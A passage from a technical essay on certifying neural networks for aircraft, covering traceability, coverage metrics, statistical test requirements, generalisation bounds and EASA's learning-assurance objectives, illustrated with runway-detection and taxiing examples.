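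This gives the code a reason to exist, since it implements the network, but it still gives no reason for the network's weights. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge this and limit the proposal to level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. At higher levels, engineers would have to check that the design is accurate and consistent and that the tests cover it, which they cannot do for weights nobody understands. The proposal is a sensible way to certify an advisory function under existing rules, but it offers little assurance about unspecified behaviour because level D requires little on that subject.

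DO-178C also has a category called parameter data items, which are data files, such as configuration tables, that influence what software does without changing the executable code. Dmitriev and colleagues reject treating a network's weights this way, even though weights seem to fit the definition, because the standard would then require the applicant to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. They think this is practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

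Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, trained a network to estimate it at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power. They assume level C. They keep the network's weights in a separate file, the option that Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected, which lets them retrain the network without changing the code.

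To make this safe for the code, they limit the total size of the weights in the file and use a formal method to check that no calculation inside the network goes outside its permitted range. This guarantee covers only the arithmetic. A file of all-zero weights would also satisfy the size limit, but the estimator would then report the same helicopter weight at every take-off. A performance test would catch such an obvious fault, so the argument that the network behaves correctly depends on that test, not on any explanation of the file's contents.

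### Tracing how the network came about

Even if a network's weights make no sense to a reader, engineers can record how they were produced. Gariel and colleagues list what determines a network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs on the aircraft and the input image. If the processes are deterministic, anyone with a full record can reproduce the network. Durand and colleagues keep such records with version control, which gives each file a digital signature that changes if anyone edits the file. For certification, however, they would require only records of the finished network and the test data. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes generating much of this documentation automatically.

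Aravantinos and Diehl also propose tracing the engineers' decisions. Developers try a network, measure it, change something and try again, so each version would link to the previous one and to the measurement that shows an improvement. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by presenting the last attempt as the first. To prevent this, developers might have to start from an approved list of simple networks and add one layer at a time, but some designs show no benefit until several layers are in place.

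These records help engineers investigate problems. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) mentions finding the root causes of anomalies as one of the benefits. But a fully documented network can still behave badly. Anyone with full records of the three taxiing networks in the shadow example could reproduce all three, but could not tell from the records which one steered the wrong way in the afternoon.

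### Linking the network to concepts people recognise

One method of looking for meaning inside a network automatically links each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl, who cite a 2017 paper by Cheng and colleagues for the method, reject it because a reviewer who sees a weight next to its examples still cannot interpret the role of a single neuron.

Later work starts from what a person would look for. Cappi and colleagues sort the visible features of a landing scene into four groups:

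| Group | Examples for a runway | Expected effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Four-sided shape, clear edges, main markings | Necessary |
| Secondary | Control tower, taxiways, tyre marks | May help, but the network must work without them |
| Tertiary | Colour of vegetation, mountains, lakes | None |
| Quaternary | Cars, central divider, traffic signs | Evidence that the object is not a runway |

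They suggest using explanation methods, which estimate the parts of an image that influenced an output, to find the concepts behind each correct detection. If the colour of the grass influenced a detection, the network has a bias that developers should remove by changing the data or retraining. This comes closer than the other proposals to examining why a piece of software exists, and it might have exposed the taxiing network's reliance on a shadow.

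Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that the categories depend on distance. From several kilometres away, the markings may be invisible, and a runway and a stretch of motorway can have the same shape and clear edges. A requirement to use the primary concepts would then not distinguish the runway from the motorway. Each explanation also covers only the images someone examines, and the list leaves out any concept nobody thought of. Cappi and colleagues propose the method for validating a model, but their results concern the dataset.

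Opinions differ on whether certification needs such explanations. Gariel and colleagues find that current techniques do not make a network as interpretable as traditional software. Durand and colleagues consider explanations useful for debugging but unnecessary for certification. They would judge the network by its performance, much as engineers qualify hardware. Vidot and colleagues expect that authorities could ask for explanations when a function is highly critical. For unspecified behaviour, the argument for requiring explanations is stronger than the argument against, because a performance figure covers only the conditions tested.

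### Networks that copy a known function

Some networks avoid the specifiability problem because they approximate something that already exists. Engineers use these networks, called surrogates, because they need less memory or computing time than the original. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a slower algorithm. Others approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses surrogates for braking distance as the running example of a tutorial.

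For a surrogate N of a known function f, an engineer can write a requirement that covers every input:

|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the ODD

Here ε is the largest acceptable error. No one needs to define a runway, and f gives the right answer for any input, including untested ones.

A network can meet its accuracy requirement and still behave in unwanted ways. Suppose an aircraft brakes at a constant 2 metres per second squared, so that its stopping distance is v²/4. At 60 metres per second it needs 900 metres, and at 61 it needs about 930. If the tolerance ε is 30 metres, a network could output 925 metres for the lower speed and 905 for the higher one. Both outputs are within the tolerance, yet the predicted distance falls as the speed rises. Nobody had to require the original formula to increase with speed, since it obviously does. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lists this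 kind of property, called partial monotony, among the requirements for surrogates. It also gives the example of requiring the output to stay between stated limits when the inputs change by up to 5 per cent. The applicant has to think of each such property, and adding these requirements does not make the weights any more traceable.

The helicopter weight estimator falls between a surrogate and a runway detector. A helicopter has a definite weight, so the correct output is well defined, but Valot and colleagues have no formula for calculating it from the 14 flight parameters. They therefore wrote statistical requirements, one of which limits the average error to 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight. The network's average error was 1.9 per cent on 2,110 test samples. An error of 20 per cent on one of those samples would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the average, so the network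 could meet this requirement and still be badly wrong about an individual take-off.

### Ordinary software has unspecified behaviour too

A defender of neural networks could reply that this standard is unfair, because conventional requirements have gaps too. The hand-written runway detector that searches for two long, converging edges would probably report a motorway as a runway, and its requirements might not mention motorways either.

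Unlike with a network, an engineer can read the edge-detection code and predict the mistake before anyone flies near a motorway, and can also predict that railway lines and canals may cause it. Aravantinos and Diehl make a similar comparison with code generators. Nobody should trust their output without a supporting argument either, but an engineer can read the generated code.

Reviewers who find something strange in a program's code can usually work out which other situations it affects. They do miss things, and a large program can be too complicated for any one person to understand. With a trained network, an engineer who discovers the motorway problem still has to test railway lines and canals to find out whether they cause it too.

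## Why does testing not rule out unintended behaviour?

Engineers cannot predict a network's mistakes by reading its weights, so the safety argument depends much more on testing than it does for conventional software. But for rare failures, the number of tests required soon becomes impractical.

### Why code coverage exposes nothing

The code that runs a basic network on board is short:

```
for each layer:
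    for each node:
        sum = bias
        for each input: sum = sum + weight * input
        if sum < 0: sum = 0
        output = sum
```

A single image runs every line. It will almost certainly also make the decision in the fifth line both true and false, since for any image a large network has some nodes with negative sums and some with positive ones. That decision contains only one condition, so the same image satisfies modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the measure for level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

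In the landing gear example, the team found the maintenance flag because no test had reached a particular line of code. A network has no such line. The three taxiing networks that trained on morning images could all run on the same code with different numbers. One morning image would give full coverage of each, including the one that steers the wrong way in the afternoon. Cofer (2023) says that coverage of a network cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data. Coverage can still help find mistakes in the code itself, such as an error-handling branch that nobody tested.

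### Measuring coverage inside the network

Researchers have tried to replace lines of code with something that varies more from one input to the next. Pei and colleagues proposed the first such measure, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017) ("neuron" is another word for a node). Let N be the set of nodes, T the set of test inputs, f(n, x) the output of node n for input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses. Then

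NC(T) = (number of nodes n in N with f(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of nodes in N)

Suppose a network has four nodes. One image raises nodes 1 and 2 above the threshold, and another raises nodes 2 and 3. Together the two images cover three of the four nodes, or 75 per cent.

Node coverage is harder to achieve than code coverage. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the nodes in three networks. But it is unclear what an engineer should do about an uncovered node, which traces to no requirement. Deleting it would not change any test result, but might improve or worsen the response to an untested input.

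Full neuron coverage can also leave most combinations of on and off nodes untested, and Cofer was concerned about new combinations. In the illustrative network with 18 hidden nodes, one input that switches them all on gives 100 per cent coverage but tests only one of up to 262,144 combinations.

Later measures are finer. K-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each node produced during training into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks. In one version, sign-sign coverage, the tester takes a node in one layer and a node in the next and looks for two inputs between which:

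- the sign of the first node changes,
- the signs of all other nodes in its layer stay the same, and
- the sign of the second node changes too.

The network with 18 hidden nodes in three layers of six has 72 such pairs between its hidden layers.

The resemblance to MC/DC is mostly formal. Each condition in the landing gear code means something, and the requirement determines what should happen when the gear goes from up to down, whereas no requirement covers node 5 changing sign. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) present a tool that calculates neuron coverage, several variants and a form of MC/DC. They tried it on networks including TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Such a tool can show that one set of tests exercises more of a network than another, but an applicant would also need a reason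 to believe that the difference matters for safety.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The early evidence was discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the result stated in its title. Robustness there means resistance to adversarial inputs, which is closer to what the joint committee calls stability. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test images designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected faults, less natural images and a more uneven distribution of predictions.

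Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and found more mixed results. Measures based on the outputs of individual nodes did not correlate with error detection, but Surprise Coverage did. This measure compares the pattern of node outputs for a test input with the patterns from the training data, so a test set scores higher if it includes unfamiliar inputs. It makes sense that unfamiliar inputs would expose more errors, and the measure could help engineers choose which images to label and test, but only if somebody has already collected the unfamiliar images.

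A newer measure called NLC avoids thresholds by calculating how widely the nodes' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a node outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order could lower the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can never reach full coverage.

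A better formula might fix these faults, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that a test set may still achieve high coverage because it shares the training set's biases. The nodes respond to features the network learned in training, so more images of the same kind will exercise them well.

Another approach uses data to look for unintended behaviour. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Späth and Daw (2024) on detecting such behaviour before a network goes into service. A review, *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), describes one method, which is to find inputs that lie within the ODD but outside the distribution of the training data. For the taxiing network, an afternoon image would be such an input if the ODD included the whole day. According to the review, a person still has to judge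 whether the network's response is undesirable. This method is more promising than counting nodes because it directs attention to the conditions that training left out, but it cannot show that the search found them all.

### How many tests a small probability needs

An applicant can also treat the network as a black box, run many tests and count the failures. Suppose each test is an independent sample of the conditions in service, and the network fails each with the same unknown probability p. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

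(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Showing that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the applicant needs over 50% more tests to reach the same bound.

The table treats each flight hour as one test and uses the same fleet as the earlier example, 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

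| Severity | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | about 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made this argument about conventional software, before the current interest in neural networks. As a rule of thumb, Littlewood and Strigini added, if a system has run for a certain time without failing and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

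Nobody demonstrates a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for conventional software by testing either, so it would be unfair to reject networks for that reason alone. But for conventional software, development assurance supplies evidence that Littlewood and Strigini's rule leaves out, and much of that evidence is missing for a network. The surrounding system may reduce the reliability required of the network, but the applicant then has to show that the rest of the system catches the network's failures.

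Aviation accepts short test campaigns for some existing systems. Luettig and colleagues describe the European rules for automatic landing in poor visibility, which limit the probability of some touchdown errors to about one in a million. One permitted method requires at least 46 successful approaches, at 90 per cent confidence. At that confidence, 46 approaches without a failure show only that fewer than about 5 per cent would fail. So short a campaign is probably defensible for a conventional landing system because engineers understand its physics. They can simulate the rare cases and use the flights to check their model. They have no comparable model of how a neural network responds to images.

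### From images to flight hours

The regulations set probabilities per flight hour, while test results for a camera-based network are usually counted per image. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every wrong output were dangerous and the errors were independent, a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per image. Showing that a network meets this limit would take about 11 billion test images without an error.

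For a runway detector, this is too pessimistic because the system runs only during landings and one missed image does no harm. Counting approaches is more sensible. If a two-hour flight ends in one approach, a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour allows 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per approach, which takes 150,000 approaches without a failure to show. The less strict limit of 1 in 10,000 that Durand and colleagues set for their detector takes 30,000.

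Estimating the probability of a failed approach from the success rate on single images requires knowing whether misses are independent. Suppose the detector misses the runway in 10 per cent of images, and an approach fails if it misses 20 in a row, or two seconds' worth. If the misses were independent, the probability of failure in any given two seconds would be 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is far better than any requirement.

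Successive images are not independent. At 70 metres per second the aircraft moves 7 metres between images, so the runway, sun, haze and any dirt on the lens are practically the same from one to the next. If the network misses the runway because of low sun, it will probably miss it in the next image as well. In the worst case, the network fails on all 20 images whenever it fails on one, and the probability of missing all 20 is 10 per cent. The true probability lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹, and only tests on whole sequences can show where.

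The same dependence reduces the number of independent tests. A set of 300,000 images might come from 390 approaches of about 770 images each. If each approach counts as one independent test, finding no failures gives a bound of 3/390, or roughly 1 in 130, instead of 1 in 100,000. Even this bound is optimistic if all the approaches took place at one airport in the same week. Slightly altered copies of an image can test stability, but they do not count as new samples of the weather or the runway.

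Developers can also compromise the test set's independence by using it too often. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from a project by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, warns that testing several models on the same test set without controls can invalidate the guarantees. Suppose a network slightly less reliable than required has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If developers test 20 such networks and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

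### What generalisation bounds guarantee

A network rarely passes every test, so applicants also need a way to deal with a measured error rate above zero. A generalisation bound limits the gap between the error rate on a sample, r̂, and the error rate r on all possible data from the same source. EASA's guidance asks applicants for such bounds. Vidot and colleagues give the general form of the traditional kind, which uses the training data:

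Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε(complexity, n, δ)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Complexity matters because training picked this network for doing well on these examples, so its training error tends to be lower than its error on new data. To allow for that, the bound has to hold for every network that training could have picked.

In the simplest version, complexity is the number M of possible networks:

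ε = √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

A weight stored in 32 bits has at most 2³² values, so a network with W weights has at most 2^(32W) versions. With n = 28,442, the size of Durand and colleagues' training set, and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 0.20 for the small illustrative network with 102 weights, ignoring its biases. A measured error of 1 per cent could therefore mean a true error of 21 per cent. For a network with a million weights, ε is about 20, and the bound gives no information because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

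More refined measures of complexity give smaller values, but for deep networks these are often still too large to be useful. Vidot and colleagues describe PAC-Bayesian bounds as tighter. These bounds measure complexity by how far training moves a probability distribution over models from its starting point. But they apply to a weighted vote among many models, so an applicant who installs a single network needs a further argument to use them. Luettig and colleagues cite the *MLEAP Final report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), from a research project for EASA, and warn that linking generalisation directly to complexity can be misleading.

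A held-out test set makes complexity irrelevant. If developers freeze the network before they use any of the m test samples, the samples had no influence on which network they chose. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

For m = 100,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 0.0085, regardless of how many weights the network has. A network that was wrong on 1 per cent of the test samples therefore has a true error rate of at most about 1.85 per cent. This bound is useful for an advisory function but is far above 10⁻⁵. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence would take about 73 billion samples. If the network makes no errors on the 100,000 samples, the zero-failure formula gives a much tighter limit of about 0.00014 at this confidence.

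### An average over the sampled conditions

In all these calculations, the true error rate is an average over the source of the samples. If the source contains only morning images, 100,000 correct answers support a strong claim about performance in the morning. More morning images would tighten the bound but still support no claim about afternoons. Luettig and colleagues observe that the guarantee applies to the distribution of the data, not to the ODD as the applicant wrote it. Conditions may also drift after certification, even if the developers did everything correctly. Cima and colleagues therefore consider any guarantee on unseen data to depend on first checking that inputs in service fit the development distribution.

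Exhaustive testing avoids the problem of sampling, but it is possible only when there are few enough inputs to list. Christensen and colleagues compressed the decision tables of two experimental collision-avoidance systems into neural networks and compared every table entry with the network's output. Their best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries, and a small lookup table corrected the rest, so the combined system is right for every entry. The test does not cover inputs that fall between table entries, and exhaustive testing is impossible for a network that takes camera images, because nobody could list every image a camera might record.

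Sampled testing can establish how well a particular frozen network performs on average, under the conditions from which the samples came, judged against the expected results that the testers supplied. This is valuable evidence for the intended function but weaker evidence about unintended behaviour, which may occur only in a rare combination of conditions. Suppose a network always fails when low sun shines on a wet runway, and those conditions occur in 1 approach out of 100,000. A test of 300,000 independent approaches would still have a 5 per cent chance of including no such case.

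Testing each combination of conditions separately would prevent good results in common combinations from hiding failures in rare ones. The airport sign classifier has 1,296 combinations, and showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 in each would take 3,000 tests without a failure per combination, or about 3.9 million in total. These tests would still provide little evidence about a condition missing from the list, such as a sign partly covered by a parked vehicle.

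## What does EASA ask for?

EASA asks for evidence from every stage of development, starting with the data. It does not expect applicants to trace a network's weights to requirements, but it does not accept test results alone. For now, its guidance excludes the most critical functions. Several stages could reveal unintended behaviour, though EASA explicitly mentions such behaviour for only a few of them.

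### From a research project to proposed rules

EASA developed its approach with Daedalean, a company that builds flight control software using machine learning. Their first project, from July 2019 to March 2020, used a visual landing system as its example and outlined a development process for learned systems. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that looks for other aircraft and dealt with matters the first had left open, such as moving a trained network onto aircraft hardware. Cima and colleagues, who wrote the second report, say the two projects together investigated every step of the process.

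EASA wrote its own guidance in parallel. It opened a first version for consultation in April 2021 and published the guidance in December 2021, followed by Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024. It published a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026.

Issue 02 is still the latest completed version. It is not binding, but EASA can apply it to an individual certification project. It consists of numbered objectives, many with "anticipated" means of compliance, which are EASA's early indications of the evidence it would accept. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that can act by themselves while a person oversees and can override them (Level 2).

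EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which means planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements, generalise well enough and be robust enough. Because this definition follows the one for development assurance, it also focuses on errors. The taxiing network that steered by a shadow came from a process with no programming errors, so addressing such behaviour depends on whether the individual objectives go further than the definition.

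### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to design and code, and the right side climbs back up through testing. EASA's process looks like a W because developers verify the network twice, first on the computers where they trained it and again after converting it for the aircraft. For the runway detector, the steps would be:

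1. Engineers write requirements for the network, its ODD and its data.
2. They collect and label images and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the type of network, the loss function and acceptable limits for measures such as stability.
4. They train candidates and compare them on the validation set until one performs well enough.
5. They evaluate the chosen network on the test set and check its stability and robustness.
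6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's processor. EASA calls the converted version the inference model.
7. They repeat the main checks on the inference model and integrate it into the AI/ML constituent, which is the network together with the data processing it needs.
8. They check that the earlier checks on the data and the network were complete.
9. They verify the constituent's requirements in the complete system.

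Developers will usually repeat some of these steps. If they correct the data and retrain the network after poor test results, they may have to collect a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

### Conditions and data

EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the conditions in which the whole system operates, from the operational design domain (ODD), which does the same for the machine learning constituent. In Objective DA-03, EASA asks applicants to define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the operational domain where they can. The ODD may be narrower than the operational domain. For example, a landing system might operate in fog while its network works only in clear air. The ODD may also include parameters that matter only to the network, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera.

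In DA-04, EASA asks for requirements on the data, including their origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness and representativeness. To check completeness, engineers can divide the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and count the images in each. If the ODD of the taxiing network had included the whole day, the afternoon boxes would have been empty, and engineers could have seen the gap before training the network. The check is useful, but it covers only the listed parameters, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. Drawing on MLEAP, the research project it commissioned, EASA expects judging completeness to take extensive expert work.

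EASA also lists ways in which people can damage a dataset while trying to improve it, such as deleting presumed outliers. If someone removes images with strong glare because they look like camera faults, the network never learns to handle glare, and the test set may also lack images with glare.

Many choices about data and training produce derived requirements, which applicants must validate and pass to the safety assessment under DA-08 and DA-09. A decision to exclude blurred images from the ODD would therefore get the same scrutiny as the half-second averaging in the landing gear warning. But this only works for decisions that somebody made and recorded, and nobody decided that the taxiing network should follow a shadow.

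### Evidence about the trained network

The objectives for learning contain most of what EASA asks about the network's behaviour:

| Objective | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical generalisation bound |
| LM-09 | Performance on the test set, reported to the safety assessment |
| LM-10 | Tests against the requirements, with an analysis showing that they cover every requirement |
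| LM-11 | An analysis of how much the result of training changes with the data, the random starting weights and the training settings |
| LM-12 | Evidence of stability under disturbances such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD |
| LM-13 | Evidence of robustness in adverse conditions |
| LM-14 | A check of the generalisation bound using the test set |
| LM-15 | A description of the final network, for use in implementation |

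For LM-04, EASA gives an example of a bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of d, n training examples and an accepted chance δ of being wrong, the gap between the training error and the error in service is less than

√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With 28,442 training images and δ = 10⁻⁶, a VC dimension of 100 gives a bound of 0.15 on the generalisation gap, and a VC dimension of 1,000 gives 0.38. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large to use and accepts bounds computed from a large test set instead. Most applicants will probably choose the test-set bounds.

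LM-11 is the closest the guidance comes to dealing with underspecification. An applicant could train the network repeatedly from different random starting weights and compare the results. But the networks may differ only on some inputs. The three taxiing networks gave identical outputs on every morning image and differed only on afternoon ones. EASA lists which changes to try in training but not which inputs to use for the comparison, so an applicant might use only familiar data and find no difference.

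LM-13 calls for tests under difficult conditions inside the ODD, such as snow and fog, as well as tests with inputs from outside the expected distribution and adversarial cases. EASA describes the adversarial cases as "not based on the requirements" but able to affect the expected behaviour. Applicants therefore have to search for some behaviour that no requirement mentions. EASA suggests that formal methods could help, although it considers them limited to local evaluations at present. It adds that developers can add the harmful inputs they find to the training data and retrain, which produces a different network that they must verify again.

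The applicant chooses the acceptable level for each measure, which EASA says generally depends on the use. For stability, EASA asks only that the disturbances be representative of the ODD. This flexibility is reasonable, since a weight estimator and a runway detector need different limits. But one learns little from a claim that a network meets LM-12 without knowing the limit and the size of the disturbances.

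### The version that flies

After training, developers freeze the weights, remove the parts of the program that only training needed, and adapt the arithmetic to the aircraft's processor. Small numerical changes can alter a decision. Suppose a detector reports a runway whenever this score is positive:

score = 0.46x₁ − 0.44x₂

For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.1, the score is −0.024, so the detector reports no runway. If the processor stores weights to only one decimal place, the weights become 0.5 and −0.4, the score becomes 0.06, and the detector reports a runway. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, both versions report a runway, so a test with that input alone would not reveal the change. Real processors round much less coarsely, but they have many more weights to round in a real network.

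In IMP-06, EASA therefore asks applicants to list the properties that conversion must preserve and to verify that it did. EASA expects this to need special methods, such as formal ones. Changes that affect the network's behaviour, such as pruning, belong in the training stage, where LM-06 requires developers to assess their effect. IMP-07 covers differences, which can be substantial, between the training computers and the aircraft's hardware. EASA says existing hardware guidance doesn't cover some features of graphics processors, including operations whose order may vary from run to run.

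Applicants then run the test set again on the inference model (IMP-08) and repeat the stability (IMP-09) and robustness (IMP-10) checks. For IMP-10, EASA mentions difficult conditions and inputs outside the expected distribution but leaves out the adversarial cases it listed for LM-13. An applicant who wanted to rely on adversarial results from the trained network would have to show under IMP-06 that conversion preserved them.

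These objectives guard well against unintended behaviour that conversion introduces, but they don't address behaviour the network already had. For example, a perfect conversion of the third taxiing network would still follow the shadow, as the original did.

### Verification of verification

Near the end of the W comes a step that EASA calls "verification of verification". It says the step supports confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour in the model and the constituent. It has three objectives:

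- DM-08 covers the data. Applicants reassess the ODD, check that all three datasets meet their requirements, and confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD.
- LM-16 covers the trained network. Applicants check that test procedures and results are correct, that they have explained any discrepancies, and that the tests cover every requirement. They also confirm that the stability checks covered the whole ODD and that the performance evaluation covered "all pairs of ODD parameters".
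- IMP-12 repeats most of LM-16 for the constituent, including the pairs.

DO-178C has a similar group of checks for conventional software, including correct test procedures, coverage of the requirements and structural coverage of the code. EASA's list replaces coverage of the code with coverage of the ODD. This makes sense because processing a single image can execute all of a network's code.

Testing pairs of conditions takes far fewer tests than testing every combination. Suppose the ODD has three parameters with two values each. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. There are also three pairs of parameters with four pairs of values each, or 12 pairs of values in total. Each test covers three of them, and four well-chosen tests cover them all:

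| Test | Sun | Runway | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Clear |
| 2 | High | Wet | Hazy |
| 3 | Low | Dry | Hazy |
| 4 | Low | Wet | Clear |

A network that always fails when the sun is low and the runway is wet does not pass test 4, however rare those conditions are in service. But it passes all four tests if it fails only when the air is also hazy.

The saving grows with the number of parameters. The airport sign classifier has 1,296 combinations of conditions but only 166 pairs of values. Covering every pair takes at least 16 tests, because four kinds of weather and four times of day make 16 pairs. The classifier's data requirements allowed a dataset in which snow appears only in the morning, which pair coverage would rule out.

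Testing each pair once gives little evidence of how often the network fails there. To show that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 for every pair, an applicant would need about 3,000 tests of each without a failure. This would take 48,000 tests spread evenly over all the combinations, while showing the same for every combination would take 3.9 million. With 48,000 tests, each combination would get only about 37, and 37 tests without a failure show only that its failure probability is below about 8 per cent. EASA does not say how many tests each pair needs or how finely to divide a continuous parameter such as distance, although both choices affect the strength of the evidence.

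Pair coverage and structural coverage also take their lists of things to cover from different sources. Structural coverage exposed the maintenance flag because the flag was in the code, whether or not anybody had thought of it. Pair coverage takes its list from the ODD, which contains only the parameters that engineers chose, so if nobody listed shadows, no pair will include them. Reassessing the ODD under DM-08 gives engineers another chance to notice an omission, but it still relies on their imagination.

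### Explanations as a supporting argument

Development explainability means explanations for engineers, authorities and accident investigators rather than pilots. EASA says it also strengthens the case that a network has no unintended function. Under EXP-02, EASA asks applicants to describe what each group needs explained. The explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, applicants then identify and document methods that meet these needs.

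EASA mentions two types of method as illustrations. Some explain a single output, for example with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Others examine the whole network, for example by finding the inputs that most strongly activate a particular node.

A saliency map would probably not have revealed the problem with the taxiing networks if engineers had used only morning images. In those images the shadow's edge lay exactly along the painted line, so the map would have highlighted the same strip of ground for all three networks. An afternoon image would have separated the two cues, but an engineer who thought of using one could have tested the network on it directly. Looking for inputs that activate a node might have worked better, because such inputs do not have to come from the dataset. A node that responded most to a soft, dark edge would have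 been a warning sign if somebody recognised what the edge was.

EASA considers learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability and accepts that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network transparent enough. Explanations are therefore most useful for finding faults in a network that has already passed its tests. An explanation that looks sensible is weaker evidence than one that reveals a fault, because it may apply only to the images that engineers examined.

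### Networks that somebody else trained

If applicants buy a trained network or adapt a public one, EASA asks them to assess whether its purpose, ODD, performance and documentation suit the new use (RU-01) and to analyse its functions (RU-02). Under RU-03, they must also analyse any functions they don't use and prepare to deactivate them. This is similar to how conventional software is handled when it contains options a particular aircraft doesn't need.

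In conventional software, a function usually has identifiable code that engineers can disable. Suppose developers turn ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, into a runway detector. They remove its last layer and train a new one to locate the corners of a runway. The network can no longer classify a photograph as a dog, so in one sense they have deactivated that function. But the earlier layers still calculate the patterns that helped distinguish dog breeds, and the new layer may give those patterns some weight. This might be harmless or even helpful. RU-03 does not specify whether removing the output is enough.

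EASA describes this kind of adaptation, called transfer learning, as common in image and language processing. It notes that early layers often learn general features, such as edges and colours, and that developers keep these features and retrain the last layers. RU-02 and RU-03 apply to the original network in transfer learning too.

A large language model makes RU-03 harder to meet because all its functions produce text through the same output. Nobody has a complete list of those functions, so an applicant could not analyse each one. An applicant could instead restrict what the rest of the aircraft accepts from the model. For example, EASA's paper includes using a model to suggest radio frequencies to pilots, and a conventional program could reject any frequency that is not on the area's list. This would limit the harm from unused functions without deactivating them, but the model could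 still suggest the wrong frequency from the list because of something irrelevant in its input.

For several objectives, including the generalisation bound and the analysis of training stability, applicants can rely on the supplier's records of how it trained the network. If those records are inadequate, applicants have to meet the objectives themselves, which may be impossible without the training data.

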